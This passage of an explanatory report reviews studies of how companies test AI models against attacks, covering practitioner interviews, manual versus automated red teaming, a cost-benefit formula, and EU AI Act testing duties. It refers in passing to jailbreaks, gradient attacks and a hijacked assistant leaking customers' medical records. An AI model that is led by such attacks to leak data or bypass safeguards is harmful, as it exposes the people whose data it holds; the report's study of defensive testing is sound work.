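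Many security analysts in the study assumed that the makers of frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow had already hardened them. Companies that rented models expected the supplier to handle security. One analyst dismissed attacks on models as "futuristic" compared with deceptive emails and malware.

This study is dated because it predates ChatGPT, and Microsoft, which carried it out, sells AI services. Kumar and colleagues asked for an ATT&CK-style catalogue of attacks and for tests that run whenever developers change a program. MITRE has since published ATLAS, and tools such as Promptfoo and RAMPART run in the ordinary build process. A company that lacked tools in 2020 could find several free ones in 2026.

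*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), another early study, examined how practitioners think about the threat. Participants mentioned conventional defences, such as passwords or encryption, in 13 of the 15 interviews and no defences in the other two. Only eight interviews included a defence against attacks on models. Nine participants believed that they already had techniques that worked as defences. They may have been right, but a company that believes this has little reason to test.

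Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners by questionnaire for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). They found that practitioners' use of defences depended on whether they had encountered threats or expected an attack.

In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) investigated why companies did so little. They recruited 21 people through the freelancing website Upwork, mostly data scientists and data engineers, and offered $89 for a 90-minute interview. The interviewers asked about everyday work before mentioning attacks, to see whether anyone would raise security unprompted.

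Almost none of the 21 people had tested a model against attacks before release, or considered it, and none watched for attacks afterwards. Their employers rarely required them to learn about the subject, so they came across it by chance. Most of the material on it was in research papers. It was often unclear whether the security staff or the developers should protect a model, and the two groups seldom talked.

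Mink and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews are better at explaining behaviour than at measuring how common it is. Because they recruited through a freelancing site, they may also have missed people in large companies with specialist teams. Still, the participants knew how to test ordinary software but did not apply the same habit to models, which suggests that the reason was partly organisational.

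### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with people who already did AI red teaming or closely related work in China. Of the 15 in the main study, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they considered a poor match for their practical needs. This is the closest any of the studies comes to explaining why testing stays manual. The researchers recruited this small group partly through personal contacts, and more than half of its members had less than a year's experience.

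Some of the obstacles were organisational. In one company, four people checked automatically generated comments against a fixed list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it. In another, managers were amused by a tester's fake weather disasters, considered using them to attract customers, and later angrily ordered the attacks to stop. The tester concluded, "They want the blue team to win", meaning the defenders. A better attack program would not help a team whose managers do not want to hear that an attack succeeded.

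Ren and colleagues also found that testing usually happened just before a product's release, when the design was hard to change. Tools that run during development could help, provided someone has the authority to delay a release when a test fails.

For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals. They had recruited some of them at a conference in 2023, so the survey is weaker evidence than its date suggests. Respondents with education (p = 0.017) or work experience (p = 0.035) in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models. Education or work experience in machine learning had no significant link to this worry.

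With 12 people, a few different answers could change these results. Kakkad and colleagues ran six such comparisons, and if the six were independent and no real links existed, the chance of at least one apparently significant result would be as high as

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26.

The paper is also inconsistent about privacy, as the text reports a link with education but the figures show one with work experience. The finding about security training is plausible and agrees with the older interviews, but this survey adds little support for it.

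No independent party appears to have measured what share of AI security testing people still do by hand. Such a figure would be hard to interpret because it could count attacks, hours of work or weaknesses found. A team might run 99% of its attacks with software and still spend most of its working hours reading the results. Anyone who calls testing "mostly manual" or "mostly automated" without saying what they are counting is therefore guessing.

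### Why people still do much of the work

A lack of skills is the reason cited most often. A good tester needs to understand both models and computer security, and few people in the older studies had learned both. This may have improved since, but Fredrikson's account suggests that agents have raised the skill requirements again. Tools can help a beginner run a known attack, but they are less help in deciding which attacks make sense for a particular product.

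Even a company with skilled staff may not test if it is unclear who is responsible for testing. Developers can regard attacks as a matter for the security team, which may regard the model as the developers' responsibility. Companies that use a supplier's model can also leave testing to the supplier, which tests the model but does not know what tools and permissions each customer will add.

Managers also see few confirmed attacks on models, so requests for money have little evidence to support them. The small number is not reassuring, because none of Mink's interviewees monitored their models for attacks. In conventional security, managers can consult a public list of flaws that intruders have exploited. ATLAS provides part of such a list for machine learning, but companies cannot use it to estimate how likely they are to become targets.

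Custom systems make it difficult to write a single test that works for all of them. Two companies can build very different assistants on the same model, and each assistant needs its own adapter and its own rule for what counts as a failure. This would explain why testers in China found the available tools poorly suited to their needs.

Limited access rules out gradient attacks on most commercial models. OpenAI also gave its selected testers a view of the safeguards that ordinary customers don't have, so customers probably need more attempts to find a weakness.

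Large organisations can afford more automated testing than small ones. At an assumed price of $1 per GPU-hour, OpenAI's search for jailbreaks would have cost $700,000, more than twice the prize money in Gray Swan's new contest. Few customers could afford that, though many could pay for a few thousand model calls. Automation also gives people more results to check, and the judges at DEF CON already struggled with 200 reports.

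### Is it rational to spend so little?

Companies may have good reasons not to invest. Apruzzese and colleagues, who studied the phishing detector described earlier, argue that real attackers seldom use the sophisticated methods in research papers. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* agrees, reporting that Microsoft's testers often did as well with simple methods as with gradients, and sometimes better, and that jailbreaks written by hand circulate much more widely online than computed strings of gibberish.

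One participant in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* had seen ordinary criminals commit fraud by exploiting gaps in an AI system, probably without knowing that the technique had a name. A company with a small security budget might therefore do better to fix its passwords and outdated software first.

The decision can be written as a simple comparison. A test is worth paying for if

cost of the test < (fall in the probability of a successful attack) × (loss from the attack).

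Suppose an attack would cost a company $1 million, and testing and repairing the model would cut the yearly probability of an attack from 4% to 2%. The expected saving is $20,000 a year, which would justify an automated test costing $5,000 a year but not a test costing $50,000 a year. Some of Mink's interviewees built sales forecasts for internal use, and for them the probability may be close to zero because outsiders can hardly reach the model.

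Most companies do not know these probabilities. Mink's interviewees hardly ever tested their models, so they could not have estimated the 4% or the 2%. They had not shown that their low spending was sensible, although it may have been.

The argument about simple attacks counts only against gradient-based tests. If criminals crop images and rewrite prompts, a company should still test with cropped images and rewritten prompts, which takes fewer resources than computing gradients.

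Expensive attacks may become cheaper. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* says that real attackers avoid costly methods because jailbreaking most models is cheap. Blocking the cheap methods would give attackers more reason to use better ones, and coding agents can already write some of these for a few dollars. A company that gives an agent access to customers' mail in 2026 therefore has a weaker case for waiting than a company using a model to forecast sales had in 2020.

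The formula includes only the company's own loss. If a hijacked assistant leaks a customer's medical records, the customer bears much of the harm, so an amount of spending that is rational for the company can still be too little for everyone else. This is a common argument for legally requiring companies to test.

### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to carry out and document adversarial testing. The article requires standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art but does not name any. Whether a scan with stored jailbreaks would be enough depends on what regulators accept as the state of the art.

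Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, to be robust and, where appropriate, to have measures against poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. It does not specify tests or a minimum robust accuracy. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

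Illinois will require audits of some AI developers from 2028. An audit can show whether a company did the testing it promised, but it improves the testing only if the auditor also asks whether the attacks were strong enough.
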